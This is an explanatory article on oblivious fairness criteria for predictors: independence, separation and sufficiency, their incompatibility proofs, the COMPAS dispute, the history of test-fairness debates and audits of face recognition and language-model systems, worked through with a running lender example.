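# Oblivious fairness criteria: judging a predictor only by the joint distribution of sensitive attribute, prediction and outcome

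## What makes a fairness criterion oblivious?

Lenders, employers and courts use statistical predictors to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. A fairness criterion is a condition that a predictor must meet to count as treating groups, such as races or sexes, fairly. Checking many of these criteria requires only three facts about each person: their group, the prediction and the outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called such criteria "oblivious" and defined the term formally. Most common group fairness measures fit this definition.

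A lender receives loan applications, each with features X (income, existing debts and years in the current job). The sensitive attribute, A, is the applicant's group, and the outcome, Y, is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. The lender must decide before it knows Y, so it computes a guess from X and perhaps A. A yes-or-no guess is a predictor, Ŷ, and here Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves the loan. Many lenders first compute a graded score, R, and approve everyone whose score is above a threshold t.

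Y stands for whatever outcome the data record, so its definition needs care. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues analysed, a person counted as defaulting if they left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days over the next 18 to 24 months. At a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, 18% of people default by this definition, though the chance of default on a particular new loan is only about 2%. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) warn in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that work on loan default often treats default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. Here the positive outcome is repayment.

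Under Definition 2.3 of Hardt and colleagues, a property of a predictor is oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome Y, the sensitive attribute A and the prediction Ŷ. This distribution gives the probability of every combination of their values. For a score, R replaces Ŷ. The definition leaves out the features X, the predictor's functional form (its formula or program), and the process that produced the predictor, including the training data.

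Suppose an analyst has a spreadsheet of the lender's records, with one row per applicant and columns only for the sensitive attribute, prediction and outcome. A criterion is oblivious if the analyst can work out whether it holds from this spreadsheet alone, without the feature columns or the lender's formula and its history. Two lenders with the same joint distribution of these three columns must therefore get the same verdict, even if one used income and the other used postcode.

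### Eight numbers

With two groups, two outcomes and two possible predictions, the joint distribution fits in a small table. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants from group a and 100 from group b.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Repays, approved (true positive) | 40 | 16 |
| Repays, refused (false negative) | 10 | 4 |
| Defaults, approved (false positive) | 10 | 16 |
| Defaults, refused (true negative) | 40 | 64 |

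Dividing each count by 200 gives eight probabilities: 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20 for group a, and 0.08, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.32 for group b. They have to add up to 1, so seven of them fix the eighth. Any oblivious criterion for this lender, including one that nobody has thought of yet, is a calculation on these numbers. The usual ones compare rates across the groups:

| Rate | Meaning | Group a | Group b |
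|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that repays | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| Approval rate | Share of the group that gets a loan | 50/100 = 0.50 | 32/100 = 0.32 |
| True positive rate | Share approved among those who repay | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Share approved among those who default | 10/50 = 0.20 | 16/80 = 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value | Share who repay among those approved | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/32 = 0.50 |

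Whether this lender looks fair depends on which row you compare. Applicants who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in both groups, and applicants who would default are also equally likely to get one in both groups. But group a gets far more loans, and half of the approved borrowers in group b default, compared with a fifth in group a. The criteria built on such comparisons fall into three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists these as standard statistical definitions.

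The seven free numbers can be read as the share of applicants who belong to group a, plus a base rate, a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each group. Everything else can be calculated from these. For example, in group b, 80% of the 20 repayers and 20% of the 80 defaulters get loans. That is 16 people from each set, so the positive predictive value is one half.

The same method works for a graded score, but the table is bigger. Ten possible scores, two groups and two outcomes give forty cells. From these, an analyst can work out the small table for any threshold the lender chooses, including a different threshold for each group.

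The table is hard to fill in practice because a lender sees repayment only from people it lent to, so the two "refused" rows need another source. The credit data above partly avoid this problem because they record default on any account, not just the loan in question. Small samples are another problem. If the 200 applicants were a sample from a larger population, the true positive rate of 0.80 in group b would be estimated from 20 people, with a standard error of about 0.09. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside and treat the joint distribution as known, reasoning that a few numbers are easy to estimate from plenty of data. The definition of obliviousness and the discussion of the table here both concern that known distribution.

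### Blind predictors and black-box audits

"Oblivious" is easily confused with "blind". A predictor is blind if it does not take A as an input, while obliviousness is a property of the criterion used to judge the predictor. An oblivious criterion still needs A, because it compares groups. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) separates the two, applying the same fairness measures to classifiers that use group membership and to classifiers that do not.

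A blind predictor can fail an oblivious test. When Hardt and colleagues applied a single credit-score threshold to everyone, black people who would not have defaulted qualified for loans much less often than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. A lender could equalise those rates by setting a separate threshold for each racial group, but its predictor would then no longer be blind. Dropping A from the inputs also does not remove the information it carried. Barocas and colleagues note that visiting pinterest.com was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such feature is a weak predictor of a person's sex, but many of them together can predict it well. The table of counts cannot show whether the lender's predictor is blind, because a blind predictor and one that uses A can both produce it.

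The confusion with black-box audits is more understandable, because Hardt and colleagues describe their tests as "black box". They mean that the tests don't examine the predictor's inner workings. In the auditing literature, the phrase usually means more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to observe a system's behaviour on queries the auditor chooses. "Query access" is a clearer name for this. Usage varies, though. In the "black-box setting" of *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), the auditor doesn't choose the cases and gets only a pool that the model has already labelled.

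An oblivious test needs only a record of past predictions with the corresponding groups and outcomes, so it can be run without querying the predictor. Journalists at ProPublica used such a record in 2016 to examine COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019), the journalists had the scores of 11,575 pretrial defendants, along with race, criminal history and whether each person went on to reoffend. They did not have COMPAS's specification or the exact features it used, but they could still compute false positive and false negative rates by race.

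The test does require knowledge of the real applicants, which query access does not supply. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the real applicants of group b sends the lender made-up applications and makes half of them likely repayers, when the true share is a fifth. If the lender still approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, the auditor will see an approval rate of 50% in group b, the same as in group a. The auditor will miss the real gap of 18 percentage points, even though the lender did nothing to hide it.

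Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, measured this kind of error on US census data. They took a model trained on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and estimated the gap between men and women in its rate of positive predictions using the population of one other state at a time. The true gap in California was 0.01. The estimates were off by about 0.13 on average, and for six states the error was large enough to reverse the conclusion under a common tolerance of 0.2. For criteria that involve Y, the auditor also needs the true outcome of every query, which does not exist for an invented loan applicant. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), on auditing language models through queries, assumes that true labels and group membership are known for its whole pool of test cases.

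Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a remedy that involves no queries. The company runs the model on its own records and releases an artificial dataset with noise added to protect privacy. In one version, the method that generates the data is designed to preserve the relationships among A, Y and Ŷ, because the fairness measures under test depend only on them.

### The ladder of information

It helps to rank tests by what they may use. In the list below, each rung keeps what the rungs before it had.

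| Rung | What the test may use | A question it can settle about the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and Ŷ | Do both groups have the same approval rate? |
| 2 | Y as well | Do repayers in both groups have the same chance of approval? |
| 3 | X as well | Do applicants with equal incomes have the same chance? |
| 4 | Query access | Would the decision change if one entry in the file were different? |
| 5 | The rule itself | Which features enter the formula, and with what weight? |
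| 6 | A causal model of the world | Does group membership lead to refusals, and by what route? |

Oblivious criteria are on the first two rungs. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, show how little information the lowest rung requires. Their auditor checks a credit model case by case and keeps four running totals: the number of people seen from each group and the number approved in each group. To compare true positive rates, the auditor keeps the same totals only for people with Y = 1. Pitsiorlas and colleagues give this smaller pool as the main reason the second audit needs more data. In the lender's case, the restriction would reduce group b from 100 usable rows to 20.

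The third rung can change whether a predictor passes a fairness test. Suppose half of group a and a fifth of group b have high incomes, and the lender approves 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners whatever their group. Overall approval rates are then 50% and 32%, as in the table of counts, but within each income band the two groups have the same approval rate. This lender would pass a test that compares people of equal income but fail one that compares overall approval rates. The result therefore depends heavily on which features the test holds equal. Barocas and colleagues point out that an employer could discriminate by demanding more education than a job needs, and a comparison among equally educated applicants would miss it.

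Criteria that depend on the joint distribution of A, X, Y and the prediction are called observational, and oblivious criteria are a subset of these. Arjovsky's *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019) instead uses "oblivious" for the whole observational class, including criteria that use the features X. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses the word in an unrelated sense, calling an algorithm "obliviously" fair if it meets a criterion without depending on which groups are protected.

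Query access lets an auditor see the lender's decisions on cases missing from the records. A complete third-rung record would already contain these decisions if past applicants had covered every possible combination of features and group, but real records have many gaps. An auditor with query access can fill a gap by changing one entry in an actual application and resubmitting it. If the form includes A, changing only that entry is a direct way to look for a predictor that is not blind.

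An auditor who has the rule itself can run it on any input and doesn't need to ask what it would predict. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call full access to a system's internals "white-box" access. They distinguish this from "outside-the-box" access, which is knowledge of how developers built the system, such as its training data and documentation. Together, the two kinds of access cover the functional form and the derivation that Definition 2.3 leaves out.

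The top rung, a causal model, is different because no lender can supply it. The lender's formula may give income a large weight, but it doesn't show why incomes differ between the groups, or whether income causes repayment or is only correlated with it. A causal model is a set of assumptions about these questions. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, note that a fully specified causal model determines the joint distribution, but that several causal models usually fit the same distribution. Hardt and colleagues had already built two scenarios that share a joint distribution but that most people would judge differently, so even perfect records of A, X, Y and Ŷ can be insufficient to identify the correct causal model.

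## Which criteria are oblivious, and can they hold together?

Independence, separation and sufficiency each require two variables to be statistically independent (written ⊥), meaning that knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Their definitions use only A, Y and the prediction, so all three criteria are oblivious.

| Family | For a score R | For a yes-or-no predictor, both groups have the same | The lender in the table of counts |
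|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | R ⊥ A | approval rate | fails: 50% and 32% |
| Separation | R ⊥ A, given Y | true positive rate and false positive rate | holds: 80% and 20% in both groups |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A, given R | repayment rate among the approved, and among the refused | fails: 80% and 50% among the approved |

Independence is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. Looser versions might require, for example, only that the lower approval rate be at least 80% of the higher one. The lender fails that too, since 32 is only 64% of 50.

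Separation compares people with the same outcome, so it allows a gap in approval rates that comes from a gap in repayment. It is also commonly called equalized odds, and Chouldechova (2017) calls it error rate balance in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Its two halves are equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups, and predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates. For graded scores, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a weaker pair of conditions. Balance for the positive class requires people with Y = 1 to have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people with Y = 0.

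Sufficiency compares outcomes across groups among people who received the same prediction. Predictive parity is the part of sufficiency that covers positive predictions, and it requires equal positive predictive values. The lender also fails the part that covers negative predictions, because 20% of the people it refuses in group a would have repaid, compared with 6% in group b.

One reason to care about sufficiency is that, without it, someone acting on the prediction may gain by treating the groups differently. Suppose a loan is profitable only if the chance of repayment is above 60%. A loan officer who sees both the lender's prediction and the applicant's group will lend to approved applicants from group a, who repay 80% of the time, and turn away approved applicants from group b, who repay 50% of the time. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) builds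 a fairness condition from this idea. A predictor meets it if a self-interested decision-maker loses almost nothing by ignoring group membership.

Calibration by group is slightly stronger than sufficiency. If 60% of people with a score of 0.7 repay their loans in each group, the score can satisfy sufficiency, but it isn't calibrated, because calibration requires 70% of them to repay. Relabelling 0.7 as 0.6 fixes this. Barocas and colleagues prove that any score satisfying sufficiency can be calibrated by relabelling, so they treat the two conditions as essentially equivalent.

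Predictive parity is easy to confuse with calibration, but Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once someone applies a threshold. Suppose a lender approves everyone scored 0.6 or 0.9, and each score matches the actual repayment rate in both groups. If 80% of the approved people in group a have the higher score, compared with only 20% in group b, then 84% of those approved in group a will repay, compared with 66% in group b.

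Equal overall accuracy is also oblivious, though it belongs to none of the three families. The lender satisfies it because its predictions are correct for 80% of applicants in each group.

### Why the criteria clash

The lender satisfies separation and fails the other two. When base rates differ, even a better-designed lender can almost never satisfy two at once, and short calculations show why. In them, p is a group's base rate and q is its approval rate, and we assume that each group contains both repayers and defaulters.

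**Independence and separation.** The people a lender approves are either repayers or defaulters, so

q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under separation, both groups have the same TPR and FPR. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

q(a) − q(b) = (p(a) − p(b)) × (TPR − FPR).

For the lender, the gap in approval rates is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The gap can be zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. In the second case, repayers are no more likely to get a loan than defaulters, so the lender would do just as well by approving applicants at random.

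*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with an invented bank. A third of experienced workers repay their mortgages on time, compared with a tenth of young workers. The bank can satisfy both criteria by selecting 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group, but this is useless as a prediction. If it selects 70% of repayers in each group while keeping each group's overall selection rate at 30%, it must select 10% of the experienced defaulters and 26% of the young ones.

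The clash matters in practice because independence is the criterion people can check without outcome data. Bargh and colleagues describe Dutch assessments that compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population, and prove that this comparison is equivalent to testing for independence. They recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on this test.

**Independence and sufficiency.** Here it helps to split the group by prediction. Repayers are either approved or refused, so

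p = q·PPV + (1 − q)·FOR

where PPV is the positive predictive value and FOR, the false omission rate, is the share of refused people who would have repaid. Under independence both groups have the same q, and under sufficiency they have the same PPV and FOR. The base rates must then be equal too. Even a perfect predictor can't get round this, because it approves exactly the people who repay and so has different approval rates whenever base rates differ. The argument also works for graded scores and for outcomes with any number of values: if both groups have the same distribution of scores, and the same distribution of outcomes at each score, they have the same distribution of outcomes overall.

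The clash between independence and separation, by contrast, depends on the outcome being binary. Suppose that in both groups a lender approves 20% of applicants who would default, 50% of those who would repay late and 80% of those who would repay promptly. If these three types make up 25%, 50% and 25% of one group and 40%, 20% and 40% of the other, the lender approves exactly half of each group. Both criteria hold, although the groups have different outcome rates and the predictions are informative.

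**Separation and sufficiency.** In a group with base rate p, approved repayers make up a fraction TPR·p of the group, and approved defaulters make up FPR·(1 − p). The positive predictive value is the repayers' share of all approvals:

PPV = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)).

The formula is easier to read as odds. The odds that an approved person repays are the group's odds of repayment, p/(1 − p), multiplied by TPR/FPR. For the lender, TPR/FPR is 4 in both groups. In group a, the odds of repayment are 1 to 1 overall and 4 to 1 among approved people, which is a repayment rate of 80%. In group b, they are 1 to 4 overall and 1 to 1 among approved people, a rate of 50%. The rates differ because the groups' overall odds differ, even though both are multiplied by the same factor.

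If base rates differ and the groups share a TPR and an FPR that are both above zero, their positive predictive values must differ. Predictive parity is still possible if the shared FPR is zero. For example, a very cautious lender could approve 30% of repayers and no defaulters in either group, which gives a positive predictive value of 100% in both. But sufficiency would still fail, because 41% of refused applicants in group a would have repaid, compared with 15% in group b. When base rates differ, full sufficiency and separation can hold together only if the predictor is always right or always wrong.

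Kleinberg and colleagues prove the corresponding result for graded scores. Their proof starts from calibration by group. If 70% of the people scored 0.7 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score, then the scores in a group add up to the number of people with Y = 1. Let x be the average score of people with Y = 0, and y the average score of people with Y = 1. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

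(1 − p)·x + p·y = p, or (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y).

Under the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means prediction is perfect, with everyone who has the outcome scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0. This result is stronger than one that assumes separation, because the balance conditions constrain only average scores, whereas separation constrains their whole distribution. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a score comes very close to meeting all three conditions, either it is close to perfect prediction or the groups have nearly equal base rates.

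None of these proofs depends on how the lender makes its predictions. They use only the joint distribution of A, Y and the prediction, which every lender produces, whether it uses a neural network, a points system or a committee. Once the base rates are fixed, the lender can choose only a TPR and an FPR for each group, and no choice of those four numbers avoids the conflict unless the predictor is perfect or, for independence and separation, useless. More features, a different formula or new training data can change those numbers, but not the arithmetic that connects them.

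A lender can, however, satisfy different criteria at different stages. Barocas and colleagues note that separation and sufficiency conflict when both apply to the same prediction. A lender could keep a calibrated score, which would satisfy sufficiency, and choose a separate threshold for each group so that the final decisions have equal error rates. Those decisions would satisfy separation but still fail sufficiency.

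### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about algorithmic fairness involved a conflict between two of these criteria. COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The "positive" outcome is therefore a bad one here, and a false positive is someone who scored 5 or more but had no new arrest within two years.

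| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from COMPAS's error rates that the tool was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that it satisfied predictive parity, and other critics of ProPublica showed that it was calibrated. Chouldechova's analysis of the same data supports both sides' figures. She found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive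 parity at the cut-off ProPublica used and at higher ones. She also found unequal error rates at all cut-offs, including the stricter one that some critics preferred.

ProPublica and Northpointe both applied oblivious criteria to the same eight counts. ProPublica tested separation, and Northpointe tested half of sufficiency. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have at least one error rate that differs between the groups, if some of the people it rates as higher risk reoffend and some do not.

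A more accurate tool could have had a smaller gap. Suppose its positive predictive value were 90% and its true positive rate 80% for both races. By the formula above, its false positive rates would be about 9% for black defendants and 6% for white defendants. The incompatibility proof explains why COMPAS had a gap, but much of the gap's size came from how often COMPAS was wrong.

Chouldechova shows that, without better predictions, if black defendants had the same positive predictive value as white defendants and their false positive rate fell to the white level, their false negative rate would have to rise to about 70%. She suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

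She also works out how unequal error rates could affect sentences. If a court gave the maximum penalty to everyone rated high risk and the minimum to everyone else, the racial gap in average penalties among people who don't reoffend would equal the difference between the two penalties times the gap in false positive rates. With penalties of zero and twelve months, ProPublica's figures imply that black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

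An oblivious test cannot show whether the gap simply reflects differences in criminal record, because that requires features. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times higher for black defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7 times, still a statistically significant difference.

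A mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset illustrates the formula. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the dataset included too many reoffenders, and that correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated within a single outcome group, but it does change predictive values, which depend on the base rate. If the error rates stayed the same, the overall positive predictive value would fall from 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's main complaint, which is about error rates, less than it affects the numbers in Northpointe's defence. However, predictive parity concerns the gap between the groups' predictive values, which could stay small while both fall.

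### The same argument about school tests

Psychologists had a similar dispute about ability tests half a century earlier. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, cites one of the first studies, in which T. Anne Cleary asked in the 1960s whether the SAT, an American college admissions test, was biased against black students at racially integrated colleges. Under her definition, a test is biased if a single line predicting grades from scores consistently overpredicts or underpredicts one group's grades. A test without this bias satisfies a version of sufficiency for average grades. At one of the three colleges she studied, the common line overpredicted black students' grades. Chouldechova notes that the testing literature still describes a calibrated test as free from "predictive bias".

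Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet Cleary's standard and still admit too few people from the lower-scoring group. He proposed that each group's share of admissions should be proportional to its share of the people who would succeed. The lender in the table of counts fails Thorndike's criterion, but unexpectedly in favor of group b. It makes 50 loans in group a, which has 50 repayers, and 32 loans in group b, which has 20. The criterion is oblivious because it depends only on approval rates and base rates, but it doesn't belong to any of the three families.

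Richard Darlington, also writing in 1971, compared the competing definitions using correlations. Suppose later success has a correlation of 0.3 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. The correlation between group membership and test scores should then be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 under Cleary's definition and 0.3 under Thorndike's. It should be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 under a definition that compares equally successful people, as separation does, and zero under independence. The four values agree only if group membership is uncorrelated with success. Otherwise, even a perfect test makes only the first three agree. Darlington had in effect found the modern incompatibility results in the simpler setting of correlations.

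### Why good scores tend to satisfy sufficiency

Cleary's criterion and Northpointe's have an advantage over rival criteria because a developer who ignores fairness and just tries to predict well will often meet them. The Bayes optimal score is the true probability that Y = 1 given everything known about a person, including their group. Among people with an optimal score of 0.7, about 70% will therefore repay, both in group a and in group b. This means the optimal score is calibrated by group, and a model that comes close to it will be nearly calibrated too.

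Barocas and colleagues checked this with census data from California, Texas and Florida. They trained a random forest, a standard model that averages many decision trees, to predict income, and did nothing to make it fair. Its scores were close to calibrated for white, black and Asian people, and for men and women.

This works only if the model's inputs distinguish the groups, either because A is one of them or because other features reveal it. Suppose the lender knew nothing about its 200 applicants that distinguished group a from group b or repayers from defaulters. It could then do no better than score everyone 0.35, the overall repayment rate. That score is too low for group a, where half repay, and too high for group b, where a fifth do.

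Barocas and colleagues conclude that requiring sufficiency may not change much, since ordinary training so often produces it. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the clash proved above also means that an optimal score will generally violate separation. The approximate calibration and unequal error rates in the COMPAS data are therefore what one would expect from any reasonably good risk score. Northpointe's defence was correct, but it relied on a criterion that is fairly easy to meet.

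### An accounting identity

The incompatibility proofs establish that some unfairness must remain, but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact formula for the total. They assume two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. Then

miscalibration + error imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share.

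Miscalibration is a weighted average of the gap in outcomes between groups at each score, so it measures violations of sufficiency. Error imbalance is a weighted average of the gap in scores between groups at each outcome, so it measures violations of the balance conditions. Both averages give more weight to scores and outcomes that are common and include many people from both groups. On the right-hand side, mean squared error is the average squared distance between score and outcome, and the last term is one group's share of the people with Y = 1 minus its share of the people with Y = 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

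We can check the identity on the table of counts. The yes-or-no predictor becomes a score if each applicant is assigned the repayment rate of all applicants with the same prediction, which is 56/82 = 0.68 for approved applicants and 14/118 = 0.12 for refused ones. The mean squared error of this score is 0.1505. Group a makes up 50 of the 70 repayers and 50 of the 130 defaulters, so its shares of the two differ by 0.3297. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a budget of 0.0496.

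On the left-hand side, error imbalance is zero because the lender satisfies separation. The gap in repayment among approved applicants is 0.30 with a weight of 0.0976, which contributes 0.0293. Among refused applicants it is 0.141 with a weight of 0.1441, which contributes 0.0203. These add up to the required 0.0496, all of which comes from violating sufficiency. If the lender satisfied sufficiency instead, with the same mean squared error, the whole 0.0496 would have to be error imbalance.

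The proof relies on splitting covariances, which measure how far two variables move together. Code A as 1 for group a and 0 for group b, and call the miscalibration term C and the error imbalance term B. C is the average covariance of Y and A among people with the same score, and B is the average covariance of R and A among people with the same outcome. A standard rule splits any covariance into an average within levels of a third variable and a part between those levels. Splitting by score gives

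Cov(Y, A) = C + Cov(R, A)

because overall calibration makes the average outcome at each score equal to the score itself. Splitting Cov(R, A) by outcome gives B plus a part that comes from differences between repayers and defaulters. With two outcomes, that part is Cov(Y, A) × m, where m is the gap between repayers' and defaulters' average scores. So B + C = Cov(Y, A) × (1 − m). Cov(Y, A) is the variance of Y times the difference in group share, and for a calibrated score the variance of Y times (1 − m) is the mean squared error.

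The result of Kleinberg and colleagues follows. If there is no miscalibration and no error imbalance, the budget must be zero, which requires perfect prediction or equal base rates.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, which cover income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four types of model on growing numbers of features and recalibrated each model for the whole population. Total unfairness closely followed the formula and generally fell as the models became more accurate. Since the identity is a theorem, the close match mainly shows that ordinary samples are large enough to estimate its terms.

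Their second experiment is more informative. They applied a range of existing methods for making predictors fairer and found that those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. The methods also tended to reduce accuracy, which made the total budget larger. On COMPAS, penalising the score gap among people who reoffended reversed the gap among those who did not.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements for yes-or-no outcomes. This is true of the total, but gaps that favour different groups can cancel each other out, so the total can be small even when the individual gaps are large. A more accurate model may also have a smaller total and still be worse on the particular measure someone cares about. A small remaining gap may be tolerable, though. Elzayn and Goldin cite 2023 work in which Andrew Bell and colleagues found that allowing small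 violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria approximately.

The link to accuracy weakens when there are more than two possible outcomes, and separation and sufficiency can then both hold without perfect prediction. In one of Elzayn and Goldin's examples, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the predictor gives 0.75 to everyone above one half and 0.25 to everyone below. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. Once you know the prediction, knowing someone's group tells you nothing more about their outcome, so sufficiency holds. Separation also holds, because people with the same outcome always get the same prediction.

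Morgan and Pass had already described when this is possible for any finite number of outcomes. The outcomes must be sortable into sets such that the features always determine which set a person's outcome is in, and the groups have the same mix of outcomes within each set. If there are only two outcomes, they can either share one set, which requires equal base rates, or be in separate sets, which requires perfect prediction.

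## Why judge a predictor without looking inside it?

An auditor often cannot look inside the predictor. The companies that sell credit scores keep their formulas and training data secret, so outsiders can study only the scores and how they relate to group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues give this as one reason for using oblivious measures. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) makes the same point about police face recognition, where many forces use a vendor's system they cannot inspect.

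The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes an audit of such a system. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm that police use to match unknown faces to photographs of people they have detained. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers to search a database of about 180,000 images. The database held another photograph of the same person in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914. A search in the first set is a true positive if it finds the right person, and a search in the second set is a false positive if it returns any match above the threshold. The laboratory ran its own searches, but the rates depend only on group, outcome and prediction.

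| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, threshold 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| True positive rate, threshold 0.8 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| False positive rate, threshold 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, threshold 0.9 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

At the lower threshold, the false positive rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men. Raising the threshold removed the gaps in false positives but created gaps in true positives. These figures don't show why the algorithm confused black women with one another so often, but they were enough for the Home Office to act on. It bought a new algorithm, which it reports can run at settings with no significant variation between groups.

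### Leaving the features out

Oblivious tests also avoid a difficult argument about features. A credit score may depend on how many bank accounts a person keeps, which could vary with culture and therefore with race. To decide whether a lender may fairly use this feature, people would have to agree on what it measures and why it differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues wanted a test that needed no such interpretation and no causal assumptions. They contrast it with a 2012 proposal by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that requires similar treatment for similar people. That requires a measure of how similar any two applicants are, which can be hard to devise.

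Somebody still has to use judgement to choose the outcome and the criterion. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, audited their own company's product, which uses language models to read medical records and recommends either that an insurer approve a treatment or that a person review the case. They compared error rates rather than approval rates, which some legal tests use, because the need for a treatment can differ by sex or age for medical reasons. They counted a recommendation as an error if a nurse who reviewed the case disagreed with it.

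The audit covered 7,166 cases under 27 sets of medical guidelines. Selvaraj and colleagues set a tolerance of five percentage points in advance and treated two groups as equivalent only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap between them fell within it. Most comparisons passed, but the one by race was inconclusive because the groups were small and the interval was wide.

These results depend heavily on the choice of outcome and measure. If the nurses were too quick to send one group's cases for further review, a system that copied them would have no measured errors. The measure also combines two kinds of error, so two groups could have equal error rates even if one mostly received wrongful approvals and the other mostly unnecessary reviews. A test of separation would compare each kind of error separately.

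### One yardstick for every predictor

The same test works for a formula, a panel of people or a language model. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) cites a 2018 comparison in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than a two-feature formula, and that ordinary people performed about as well.

In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) applied the same fairness measure to a random forest and several versions of the language model Llama. The models predicted the best housing that each of 471 homeless people would reach, on a four-level scale from staying on the street to permanent supportive housing. For each level, Lee and colleagues compared the true positive rate in each racial group and sex with the overall rate. The largest gap was 17 percentage points for the random forest, 21 for a Llama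 model trained on the same task, and 10 when the trained model also read summaries of outreach workers' notes. They could make this comparison without knowing how the model used the notes.

Judging all predictors by the same fairness criteria can favour a poor one, though. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a set of decision trees trained on hospital data could predict which patients would soon leave hospital and which would need intensive care. GPT-4 was the fairest on measures of separation and independence. But it scored a patient with the outcome above one without it only 63% of the time on one task and 60% on the other, compared with 85% and 89% for the trees.

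Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, audited three conventional types of model and two language models on census, mortgage and hospital records. At its initial threshold, the smaller language model classified fewer than 0.1% of people as employed, when 45% were. With so few positive predictions, its rates could hardly differ between men and women. Those language models are now old, but the problem is general, so an audit has to report accuracy alongside the fairness measures.

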